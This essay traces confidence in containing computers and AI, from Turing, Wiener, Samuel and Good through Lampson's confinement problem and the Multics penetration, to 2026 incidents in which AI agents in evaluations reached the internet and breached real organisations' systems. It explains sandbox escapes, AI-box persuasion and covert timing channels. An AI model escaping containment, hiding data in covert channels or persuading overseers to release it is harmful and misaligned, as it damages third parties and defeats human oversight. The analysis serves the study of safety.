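# Historical overconfidence in the containment of powerful computing and AI systems

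## What containment means and when confidence in it is excessive

In computing, containment means limiting what a system can reach or affect, whatever the system or its users try to do. Since the 1950s, developers of powerful computers, and later of artificial intelligence (AI), have relied on off switches, isolation between programs, limits written into a program's own code, tests run without outside connections, and restricted access. Some of these measures held, but others failed after their makers had vouched for them, which raises the question of whether developers tend to trust containment more than the evidence justifies.

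A case from 2026 shows that a claim about containment can be badly wrong. The AI company Anthropic was running evaluations (tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves) in which its Claude models had to solve hacking exercises. The prompt, the written instructions at the start of a run, stated that the model had no internet access. In fact it did, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts how models broke into the systems of real organisations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, a column by a manager at a security firm, points out that the boundaries enforced by the technology differed from those set in the instructions.

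### What counts as containment

The usual tool for containing a program is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep the program from reaching other systems. Much recent concern is about sandboxes that hold AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a command line or a browser to pursue a task over many steps. If a sandbox has no route to the internet, an agent inside it stays offline even if it tries every address it can find. An instruction in the prompt to stay offline gives no such assurance, because it works only if the model follows it.

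OpenAI made similar distinctions after its agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes between monitoring, which detects worrying behaviour, alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely, and security measures, which "limit what AI systems can access or affect". Only the security measures are containment as the term is used here. Recovery is also separate, because cancelling stolen passwords, restoring data and telling the victims all begin after harm has happened.

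The separation matters because evidence that a model behaves well reveals little about whether its sandbox is sound, and vice versa. To measure raw ability, Anthropic ran its exercises without the safeguards it ships with its public models, and it concedes that this is safe only if containment works. In a later assessment, it concluded that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and also that the models should have behaved acceptably when other layers of defence failed. These conclusions are compatible because one event can expose faults in both the sandbox and the model.

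Some measures involve both detection and containment. An off switch limits what a system can do next, but only after someone notices a reason to use it. OpenAI's newer monitoring works the same way. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something concerning, and for the most serious alerts it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The alert is a form of detection and the pause is a form of containment, but neither stops what the agent does before the pause.

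### What counts as overconfidence

The psychology reference-work entry *Overconfidence* describes overconfidence as being more confident than one deserves to be, which requires a benchmark to measure the confidence against. Overconfidence is different from optimism and from confidence as such. For containment, the natural benchmark is the evidence available at the time, so overconfidence here means more confidence in a containment measure than that evidence justified.

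Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* separates three things that psychologists call overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too precise in one's beliefs. One can occur without another. In the paper's experiments, people facing difficult tasks overestimated how well they had done while wrongly believing that they had done worse than others. A laboratory could likewise be right that its sandbox is better than its competitors' and still be far too sure that it will hold, since a lead over competitors is weak evidence of security when the whole field is new to the problem.

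"Available" should cover what the developer knew and what the trade's normal checks at the time would have found, but not a flaw that came to light only because of the failure. People will disagree about which checks were normal, and in some cases that is most of the disagreement.

An invented example helps distinguish overconfidence from other failures. A company leaves an AI agent running overnight in a sandbox. By morning, the agent has reached an outside server through a service that the sandbox shares with other machines, and has altered records there. Two weeks earlier, a tester had reported that this service let some traffic out. The team was overconfident because, despite this report, it told its managers that the agent could not get out and started the run without fixing the service or repeating the test.

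Now suppose that nobody had seen a program get out by such a route, and that the team had tested every route specialists knew of and told its managers exactly that. The team would then have been ignorant of a new risk. Something similar happened with a model that OpenAI had trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use revealed novel failures that earlier evaluations had not captured, and that the company paused access. But ignorance excuses the invented team only if its claim was modest. If it had promised that the agent could never get out, it would have been overconfident even without the tester's report, because tests of the known routes cannot support a promise about all routes.

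Containment can also fail through carelessness, even when the design is sound. For example, a checklist tells an engineer to disconnect the shared service, and the engineer ticks the box but forgets to do it. Nobody has misjudged the strength of the sandbox as designed, but the company never had that sandbox in place. Irregular, the contractor that built Anthropic's exercises, gives this type of explanation. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the events to internet access "unintentionally made available", and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the firm insists no "sandbox escape" took place. A manager can still be overconfident in such a case by treating the ticked box as proof and never having anyone test the connection.

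In another version, the team knows about the leak. It estimates a one in fifty chance that the agent will find the leak, decides that the results are worth the risk, and writes both judgements down. This may be a terrible decision, but the team isn't overconfident, because its beliefs match its evidence. The right complaint is that it risked someone else's property, since the owner of the outside server never agreed. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* also distinguishes overconfidence from risk tolerance in young people, who seem to make riskier choices and may simply tolerate more risk.

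In the final version, the breach is bad luck. Independent testers have attacked the sandbox for months and estimate one breach in ten thousand runs. The team quotes that figure and keeps a second safeguard in place, but a breach happens on this run. A single failure is some evidence against the estimate, but not enough to show that the team was wrong to rely on it. Conversely, if the agent in the first version had by luck never found the leak, the team that ignored its tester would have been just as overconfident, and probably nobody would have written about it.

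### Confidence in words and in conduct

A containment claim is a statement that a given measure will hold, or a decision that makes sense only if one assumes it will. "The agent cannot reach the internet" is such a statement. Such decisions include removing a backup because the main safeguard seems sufficient, and continuing a run after an alarm on the assumption that the alarm must be wrong. Decisions can be better evidence of what people believed than statements are, because removing a backup can be much riskier than issuing a press release.

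Behavior is also easy to misread, because it depends on what people want as well as on what they believe. A team may continue after an alarm because it trusts the sandbox, or because it has a deadline and is willing to take the risk. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. It may have trusted the isolation of the remaining runs, or it may have accepted a risk it thought tolerable to save computing (OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors). The choice of coverage does not show which. OpenAI's actions after the breach are easier to interpret, because companies seldom halt training while they are still confident in their containment. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by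 trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

### Four questions for each case

Engineers in safety-critical industries have a format for stating this kind of confidence openly. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the safety case, a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Most of the historical record contains nothing so orderly, and one has to piece the argument together from manuals, memos and decisions. Four questions do most of the work:

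- What did the developer claim, in words or by conduct?
- What warning existed beforehand?
- What did the measure depend on?
- What followed?

Claiming "there is no way out" requires much more support than claiming "we found no way out." A prior warning is a documented report, test result or argument, available before a failure, that the containment measure might not hold. Some warnings deserve much more weight than others. A test report that names the leaking service is far more useful to a team deciding what to do in a specific situation than a general warning that any sandbox can fail. A warning's weight also depends on who received it and how many similar warnings had been false alarms.

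Asking what a measure depended on tends to reveal conditions that nobody wrote down. The hypothetical sandbox depended on the shared service staying closed. If the alarm sent its messages through that same service, one fault could defeat both the sandbox and the alarm, which the team had counted as separate safeguards. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The question about what followed covers harm, near misses and changes of practice, as well as cases in which the measure held.

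### Hindsight bias and the choice of sources

Anyone who asks these questions today already knows how each case ended, and people tend to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once they know it. The classic demonstration of this hindsight bias is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who were not told the result put the likelihood of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. The effect also appeared when the reported outcome was false. Students told that the Gurkhas had won put the likelihood of that outcome at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those told no outcome. Across four such stories and 24 comparisons,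 reporting an outcome raised its judged likelihood every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. One line in the account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Hindsight can distort prior warnings in the same way. After an accident, a memo that was one of fifty on somebody's desk seems like the one that everyone should have read. Fischhoff cites the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of the attack on Pearl Harbor that a signal is always clear after the event and obscure before it. In *Hindsight bias*, a later introduction to his papers on the subject, he credits her with showing how the bias led people to blame the navy's commander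 for missing signals that noise had hidden.

When Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the result, the average inflation fell only to 9.2 points, a drop that could have been due to chance. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who did not know the result, it was still 8.7 points. A historian judging what a developer should have foreseen faces a task very close to that second one.

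The size of hindsight bias in judgments of short stories about unfamiliar wars is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeated experiments, lists one successful replication and two failures, which may be the same Brazilian study listed twice. The successful replication, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations). The Brazilian study, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues, had 431 participants and found no significant difference between the groups, though pooling all its comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. It would therefore be rash to apply Fischhoff's percentages to accident inquiries. However, Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that the bias has been found in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. It also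 reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, while helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might help.

That is one reason to prefer documents written before a failure, such as dated test reports. Another is that people misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had given. An engineer who says years later that "we all knew" may be sincere, and a company facing a lawsuit has a motive to say that nobody could have known.

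Early documents can also mislead, because some are advertising and private doubts often go unrecorded. Later investigations are usually the better source on how a measure failed, because investigators have had time to look. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but withdrew that reading six weeks later after a fuller analysis. The revision deserves more weight than the first account in explaining why the models acted as they did. The line in the prompt is still the best evidence of what the company believed about its test environment before the incidents.

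## Early arguments about switching off or isolating an intelligent machine

The early debate about controlling intelligent machines was mostly about switching them off. Isolation became the usual proposal later, once there were computer networks to isolate machines from. No machine of the 1950s or 1960s could have resisted its operators, so the debate produced arguments and forecasts rather than test results.

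### Turing's talks of 1951

The British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised the subject in two BBC radio talks in 1951. In "Can Digital Computers Think?", broadcast on 15 May, he asked where people would stand if machines came to think better than they do. He answered that even if the machines could be kept subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", people would feel greatly humbled as a species (quoted in Gonçalves, 2023, *Irony with a Point*). Turing considered the danger remote, but thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

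Turing neither claimed nor denied that the switch would work. He granted it for the sake of a point about human pride.

Turing gave the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), on a discussion programme. He supposed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible, and predicted that they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). He didn't say whether people would still be able to switch the machines off by then. The two talks are compatible if switching off works only for a while, but he never made that argument.

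Gonçalves reads both passages as satire with a serious point. On this reading, Turing was mocking intellectuals who feared for their own standing, but he sincerely believed that such machines could exist. That seems right, and it means neither talk includes a claim about containment. The talks aren't much of a warning either, since an engineer in 1951 could not have acted on them.

*Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes how three speakers treated the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's dictum that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to perform. The physicist Douglas Hartree accepted it, and said that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Max Newman, a mathematician at Manchester, had reservations, because a program of moderate length can lead to calculations whose course its author cannot predict.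 Turing agreed that a machine does only what we order it to do, short of a mechanical fault, but he saw no need to suppose that we know the consequences of our orders.

### Wiener's argument of 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked a comfortable view he found among the public, that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and that people can therefore interfere with it, or change its policy, whenever they like.

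Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they make, but argued that they may understand it only long after it has finished its task. He cited checkers programs that improved with experience and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat their programmers. He concluded that the designers and operators of such machines lose an effective understanding of many of the steps the machines take to reach their conclusions.

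Wiener then argued that people act too slowly. By the time a driver has noticed the danger and stopped the car, it may already have hit a wall. Even an operator with a working switch may not know until too late when to use it. Wiener compared this operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because his body does not tell him what position he is in.

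The remaining premise is that people describe what they want incompletely, and a machine pursues what they described. Wiener illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. The military example was a more immediate concern in 1960. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so programmers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country.

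Wiener concluded from these premises that if we use a machine that acts so fast and irrevocably that we cannot intervene before it finishes, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire.

Wiener's argument depends on the machine acting too fast for people to intervene, and one of his own examples doesn't satisfy that condition. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The surplus would have built up slowly, and anybody who walked through the warehouse could have stopped it. The example does show that a switch is useless without information, but a monthly stock report would have provided enough to remove the danger.

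The conclusion also omits some alternatives, such as slowing the machine down, limiting what it can reach, or leaving the irrevocable step to a person. Four years later, Wiener himself came close to the last of these in a U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964). He objected to machines that would tell people when to press the nuclear button. He wanted systems that would work out what happens if people press it under many different circumstances, and that would tell them when not to. When the interviewer asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind, Wiener answered, "If we let them." He thought the danger lay in people who, out of laziness or cowardice, would rather leave the decision to the machine.

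This position is more hopeful than his 1960 one, because it implies that people can keep control by refusing to delegate. But it depends on their having time to decide, which he doubted in 1960.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program of the kind that Wiener used as evidence, and the profile *Arthur Samuel* credits him with the best work of the period on making computers learn from experience. He replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine does not work by magic, has no will, and produces nothing that people have not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. The last claim was a slogan that Wiener had attacked in May, and Samuel added the words "Wiener, to the contrary" to it, as Freethink's *AI doomerism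 isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* notes.

Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by following rules the programmer also specified. On his account, a machine can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

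That closing dilemma is weaker than it looks, because many serious people accepted its second half. Turing based his case for thinking machines on the idea that a brain is a sort of machine. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leading AI researchers of the time, held that a man is exactly as determinate as a computer.

Samuel's reply does address part of Wiener's argument. Wiener compared the intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up directing his Roman master, and said that Butler's catastrophe, the dominance of the machine, was coming nearer. A slave has aims of his own before anyone gives him an order. If a machine has none, the comparison fails, and so does the idea that it would want to be in charge. Samuel had the better case on this point in 1960, when no program had goals that its author had not supplied in some form.

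But a machine doesn't need a will to act too fast for its operators, just as the car in Wiener's example can hit a wall before the driver can react. The premise about understanding also largely holds, because a programmer can supply every rule and still be unable to work out in time what the rules will lead to. Turing had made that point on the radio nine years earlier.

Samuel's reply lends some support to the premise about purposes. A machine that adds no purpose of its own will carry out a badly stated purpose literally, as the genies and talismans of folklore do, and this was Wiener's complaint. The "subsidiary intentions" could also be surprising, because someone who writes the rules for deriving them does not necessarily know which ones the machine will derive.

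### What the checkers program showed

Samuel's own program is a good test of the disagreement, because his account, published in July 1959, recorded in detail what he put into the program and what it learned. The program looked several moves ahead and scored each resulting position by adding up numerical features of the board, each weighted by its importance. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, but he did not supply the correct weights because he didn't know them.

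To learn, the program played against itself as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move and replaced features that seemed unimportant with others from the list. Beta kept the same scoring system throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's system. If Alpha lost too many games, usually three, the program made a drastic and arbitrary change to Alpha's scoring. In an early series of 28 games, the program replaced 29 features, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Samuel reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who wrote its program.

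Wiener was right, at least, that a program could behave in ways its programmer had not planned. Samuel did not set the weights that won the games, and he could not have written them down beforehand. He also ran into oscillations caused by neglecting what he called a seemingly trivial point in the updating procedure. He likened them to the instability that long delays in a feedback loop cause in electrical circuits.

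Samuel was right that the goal was his. He fixed one term, the advantage in pieces, and the program could not alter it because it was in effect an instruction "defining its task". But he also remarked that reversing the sign of this term would make the program play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. Its learning would then only make it better at losing them. This supports Wiener more than Samuel, because greater skill would not correct a mistake in the goal.

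Such a mistake would have been harmless in Samuel's program, because losing a game did no damage. The program usually took about 30 seconds over a move, and Samuel could return it to an earlier condition by hand if the learning was going wrong. Human intervention was an adequate safeguard here because the action was slow and reversible and Samuel could see what was happening, but neither man's general thesis follows from this case.

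The program's strength is also easy to overstate. In its most famous victory, over a player named Nealey, it made a move that an earlier commentary had praised as a masterstroke. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* points out that the move was a terrible blunder, and that Nealey missed the resulting chance to draw. Beating its own author at checkers was a fairly easy test, and a program that can do that is still far from being a machine that people cannot stop.

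### Control through understanding

Samuel later turned his reply into something closer to a containment claim. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune*, reports Samuel's view that people will have to understand intelligence better to build more intelligent machines, and that their ability to control a mechanical brain will grow with their understanding. In his view, man, as the originator, would "necessarily be on top".

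This is a stronger claim than the denial of a will. It assumes that programmers must spell out how a machine is to think, in which case every advance in the machine does require an advance in their understanding. But if the machine learns from examples, they can improve it without understanding it much better than before. Samuel himself had written in 1959 that networks of randomly connected switches, trained by reward and punishment, should lead to general-purpose learning machines, though he thought practical devices were a long way off. By 1964 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had built such a network, the Perceptron, which could improve its ability to recognise letters and numbers.

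Samuel conceded to Burck that someone might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and that it might act independently of people. But he put the chance at about that of every American having a coronary on the same night. He could reasonably doubt that anyone would build one soon, since Burck cites an estimate that duplicating the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion. But nobody knew enough about the brain to justify a probability that close to zero, and nobody had shown that a machine would have to copy the whole brain before it could act in ways its makers did not foresee. Samuel's estimate was therefore overconfident in 1964 by the definition used here, regardless of what happened later. Today's large AI models are trained networks whose inner workings their developers only partly understand.

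Samuel also told Burck that his program used no technique unknown to people and beat him because it made in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. He meant this as reassurance, but it is also a clear statement of Wiener's premise about speed.

Burck gives one example of how such warnings were received outside the laboratory. He describes an article in *Science* by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who worried that military computer systems would react too fast for the people nominally in charge to exercise judgment. Burck thought this a valid point, but he also took the existence of the warnings as evidence that people were unlikely to overlook them, and added that experts were already studying the problem of speed. The experts' work was some reason for reassurance, but the existence of the warnings was not, because people can read a warning and agree with it without acting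 on it.

Two decades after the exchange, Samuel thought events had settled it. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern with automation as an "almost paranoid obsession" and Wiener's fears as largely unjustified, since computers had contributed so much to human progress. Samuel was right about the contribution, and anyone who had expected a takeover by 1981 had been wrong. However, Wiener's conclusion was about learning machines whose actions are too fast and irrevocable for people to interrupt. Most computers in those years ran fixed programs on tasks that people could check afterwards, so their good record shows little about what would happen with the machines Wiener described.

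### Good's condition

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

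Good's proviso no longer relies on an operator's switch. He expected humans to be so far behind the machine that they would need its advice on how to control it. They would also need to trust that advice, but a machine that reliably gives honest advice about its own control is already largely under control, and one that isn't might give misleading advice that sounds just as good.

The proviso is not quite circular, because a docile machine could still help people prepare for a later, more capable one. But someone has to establish that the early machine is docile by means other than asking it. Wiener would have doubted that a machine could be both docile and highly intelligent, since he wrote in 1960 that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. Neither man had a way to test whether it could.

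### Keeping a dangerous AI off the network

Once computers were networked, isolation became another possible safeguard. Developers could build a powerful AI on a machine with no outside connection, study it there, and connect it only after satisfying themselves that it was safe. This has an advantage over the off switch, because nobody has to react in time. It assumes that the isolation would work and that developers would choose to use it.

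The philosopher David Chalmers examined the first assumption in *The Singularity* (2010), an analysis of Good's intelligence explosion. He considered building advanced AI inside a simulated world, with no means of acting directly on ours. Ideally, the simulation would be "leakproof", meaning that no information could pass from it to the real world. But a perfectly sealed AI would be pointless, because people can't observe or benefit from a system unless some information comes out. Once people receive its output, the AI can affect the world through their actions, and a system much more intelligent than they are might find ways to persuade or deceive them.

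Chalmers's argument applies even if the isolation has no technical flaws. But it is an argument against perfect isolation, and partial isolation varies enormously. A system that prints mathematical proofs for experts to check has far fewer opportunities to cause harm than one that writes to thousands of strangers at once, though both give people information. Chalmers still recommended building the first such systems in virtual worlds. His argument suggests that usefulness and isolation conflict, so developers under pressure to make a system useful will also be under pressure to isolate it less.

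In 2002, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began a series of role-plays to show that a confined AI would be able to persuade people to release it. He played the AI and reportedly talked three of five volunteer gatekeepers into releasing him. This is very weak evidence because there were few players, they were self-selected, and no transcripts were published.

At the other extreme, a speaker quoted by Information Age claimed that a machine able to communicate with other computers and distribute itself around the world has escaped "in the instant that it is invented". The claim depends on the machine being connected to a network from the start. A machine built offline has not yet escaped, so the second assumption, about what developers would choose, deserves more attention than it used to get.

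### Connecting ChatGPT to the web

In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let its chatbot, ChatGPT, search and read the web, run computer code and use other companies' services. Only a small group of users had access at first, the browsing tool could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the code ran in a sandbox behind a firewall. Even with these restrictions, a leading developer had deliberately connected its best-known model to the internet to make it more useful. AI agents with web access have since become ordinary commercial products.

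This surprised anyone who had assumed that advanced AI would at first be kept isolated. But it shows overconfidence in containment only if OpenAI believed that the model was dangerous and trusted the remaining restrictions to contain it. Documents from the time suggest that OpenAI believed otherwise. *WebGPT* (Nakano et al., 2021), an OpenAI paper on an earlier model with a text-based web browser, judged it very unlikely that the model would do harm through the browser, partly because the browser allowed so few actions and partly because the model's abilities seemed far below what it would need to get around the limits. The paper added that the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise as models became more capable.

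Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, also tested whether early versions could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Its preliminary finding was that they could not do so effectively. The group did not have the final version, and failure in preliminary trials does not prove that a model lacks an ability. Still, the decision to connect the models of 2023 seems to reflect a judgement that they were not very dangerous, and OpenAI had reasonable evidence for that.

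That evidence covered those models and did not necessarily apply to their successors. People had assumed that somebody would recognise a dangerous AI and keep it disconnected. In practice, each new model was somewhat more capable than one already online, and customers came to depend on the connection. A developer now has to notice that a model has crossed a threshold and then remove a feature people are paying for, which is much harder than withholding it from the start.

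The forecast that developers would keep dangerous systems offline is the clearer case of overconfidence, if there was any. The people who made it had little evidence about what companies would do when connected products were worth more than isolated ones. Developers still use isolation for particular tests, including some of those behind the 2026 breaches, but the products they sell are normally online.

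## Isolation between users and programs on shared computers

Operators of shared computers had to isolate programs from one another decades before anyone proposed isolating an AI. Their experience is more informative than the early debate about off switches, because people attacked shared computers and recorded what happened.

### Why sharing a computer created the problem

Until the 1960s, most computers worked in batches, with staff running one job to completion before starting the next. Before a secret job they could remove other people's tapes, and afterwards they could clear the memory, so security mostly meant locking the room and checking who came in.

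Time-sharing, which spread during the 1960s, ended that arrangement. A time-sharing computer works on each job for a moment, then switches to the next, so quickly that users seldom notice one another. This made good use of a very expensive machine and let people work from terminals many miles away. But different people's programs were now in memory together, and the operating system, the master program that allots memory and processor time, had to separate them because a locked door no longer could. Anyone who could alter the operating system, or get it to grant access it shouldn't, could get at everyone's data.

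The American armed forces had a particular difficulty because their users held different security clearances. If the military could not trust the operating system, it had to buy a separate computer for each level of secrecy or clear every user to the highest level. An Air Force panel thought this might be costing the Air Force alone $100 million a year.

### The Ware and Anderson reports

In 1967 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency organised a task force on the security of shared computers, led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is usually called the Ware report. The task force thought that existing technology could make a shared computer acceptably secure if every user had a clearance and worked at a protected terminal, but not if some users had no clearance and worked at unprotected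 terminals. It wrote that putting classified information on the second kind of system was unwise unless the owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure.

The Defense Science Board task force explained that operating systems were too large to test under every set of conditions that might arise. It said the most serious risk in the software was probably loopholes that the designers had not foreseen, and it recommended that someone other than the builders certify each system.

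Ware's group wanted to relax the Pentagon rules that at the time prohibited time-sharing systems for classified work, so that people could gain experience with them. It also suggested a compromise: a computer would alternate between secret and open sessions. Between sessions, staff would log everybody out, disconnect the discs that held secrets, run blank paper through the printers and change the ribbons. This sacrifices much of the convenience of time-sharing, but people can check most of these steps by looking.

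The report was a specific advance warning from experts, but few people outside defence could read it. The Pentagon kept it classified as Confidential until October 1975, although everything in it could be found in a good technical library. A bank that bought a time-sharing computer in 1972 had probably never heard of the report, but a defence contractor had much less excuse for not knowing about it.

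*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) summarised the considerably more pessimistic views of an Air Force panel. The panel concentrated on the malicious user, who has legitimate access to the machine and tries to take control of it. Manufacturers had dismissed this threat as unrealistic in the commercial world, so they had built their controls to contain accidents rather than attackers who deliberately look for a system's weakest point.

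The panel also criticized the usual way of checking security, which was to have a "tiger team" of experts try to break in and then patch the holes it found. The result depends heavily on who is on the team. Patching the known holes gives no assurance that there are no others, and the panel argued that if the team finds nothing, the system's security is still unknown. No tiger team known to the panel had ever failed to break in. The panel saw little chance of securing a system that had not been designed for security from the start.

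"Unknown" is a little too strong, because if a skilled team spends months on a system and finds nothing, the system is less likely to have easily found holes. Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues broke into a major time-sharing system, and in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System* they also point out that such testing is a cost-effective way to improve security until better designs arrive. The panel's objection applies much more strongly to using tests to certify a system than to using them to repair one.

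The panel wanted a "reference monitor" rather than more patches. This mechanism would check every attempt by a program to access data. It had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for someone to prove it correct. Operating systems of the time were far too large for anyone to begin such a proof.

Anderson's panel also thought the Ware report might have done harm by listing criteria that were necessary for security but not sufficient. Presumably the danger was that a buyer would find that a system met every criterion and believe it was secure.

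### Lampson's confinement problem

Both reports were mostly about programs that reach data they have no permission to see. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, considered a program that has permission to see the data and passes it to somebody else. He called preventing this the confinement problem. Suppose a firm runs its accounts through a tax program written by an outsider. The program has to read the accounts, but the firm doesn't want the outsider to read them. A tax error leaves wrong figures as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

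The obvious ways for a program to leak data are to write it to a file that the program's author can read or to send a message. The operating system can block those, but other ways are harder to block. For example, if the author receives a copy of the bill for using the program, the program can hide a little information in the amount.

The program can even leak information through its effect on the speed of the machine. Suppose the tax program shares a disc with another program that belongs to its author. To send a one, the tax program keeps the disc busy for a second, and to send a zero it leaves the disc alone. The author's other program never touches the accounts, but it can detect each digit from the delay in its own disc requests. Lampson called a route like this, which nobody intended for communication, a covert channel. Other users' activity adds noise, but he pointed out that a suitable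 code can get the message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the effect isn't zero. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* describes a simpler case, in which one program fills up a table that the whole system shares and another checks whether the table is full.

A system can leak even when every permission on it is correct. Forbidding a program to call on any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson thought this quite impractical, because programs need the operating system for almost everything. He proposed instead that the customer decide in advance what the program's visible effects should be, and that the operating system enforce this by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disc requests. He warned that this could be very inefficient. Sharing a computer is efficient because one program can use whatever another leaves idle, but this also lets one program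 signal to another by varying how much of the machine it uses.

He suggested that a less demanding option is to tolerate some leakage but limit its rate. How much leakage is tolerable depends on the secret. At one bit per second, a program would take about two minutes to leak a 128-bit encryption key, but about 250,000 years to leak a terabyte of data.

Lampson's confidence roughly matched his evidence. He claimed only that a trustworthy operating system was possible. Its designers would have to list every channel and then block each one, and he doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. He wrote that his own examples covered the full range of possibilities he had been able to think of.

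### The Multics evaluation

Multics was a good test of whether careful design could solve these problems. Its designers conceived it in 1965 as a "computer utility", a large machine that would serve many customers at once. Because those customers might have conflicting interests, the designers made security a primary goal from the beginning. The system arranged programs in concentric rings of privilege, with the core of the operating system in the innermost ring, and attached to every file a list of who could use it.

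The Air Force was considering Multics for its Pentagon Data Services Center, which had to serve users at every level from unclassified to top secret. It proposed to Honeywell, the manufacturer, a research project to improve the system's security. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that Honeywell declined at first because it considered Multics secure enough. The Air Force's Electronic Systems Division therefore had two of its officers, Lieutenant Paul Karger and Major Roger Schell, attack Multics to provide evidence that it needed improvement.

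The evaluators therefore wanted to find holes, and Schell had also managed the Anderson study, which had predicted that they would. This matters little because they demonstrated the holes on working machines, though it would be a serious problem if the evidence were only their opinion.

Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, report on work from March 1972 to June 1973, mainly on Multics computers at MIT and at an Air Force centre in Rome, New York. Both men had once worked on Multics at MIT, but they used no privileged accounts to break into the MIT machine. They found weaknesses in the hardware, software and operating procedures, although they did not examine several major parts of the system. They could read and alter protected data, copy the password file and erase their traces. A developer recalls on the history site Multicians that the team handed over the developer's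 own password on a slip of paper at a meeting in a Honeywell conference room.

Karger and Schell estimated that their penetration of Multics took no more than 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. They thought a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience programming Multics could have done it. They found three of the software flaws in an hour or less each.

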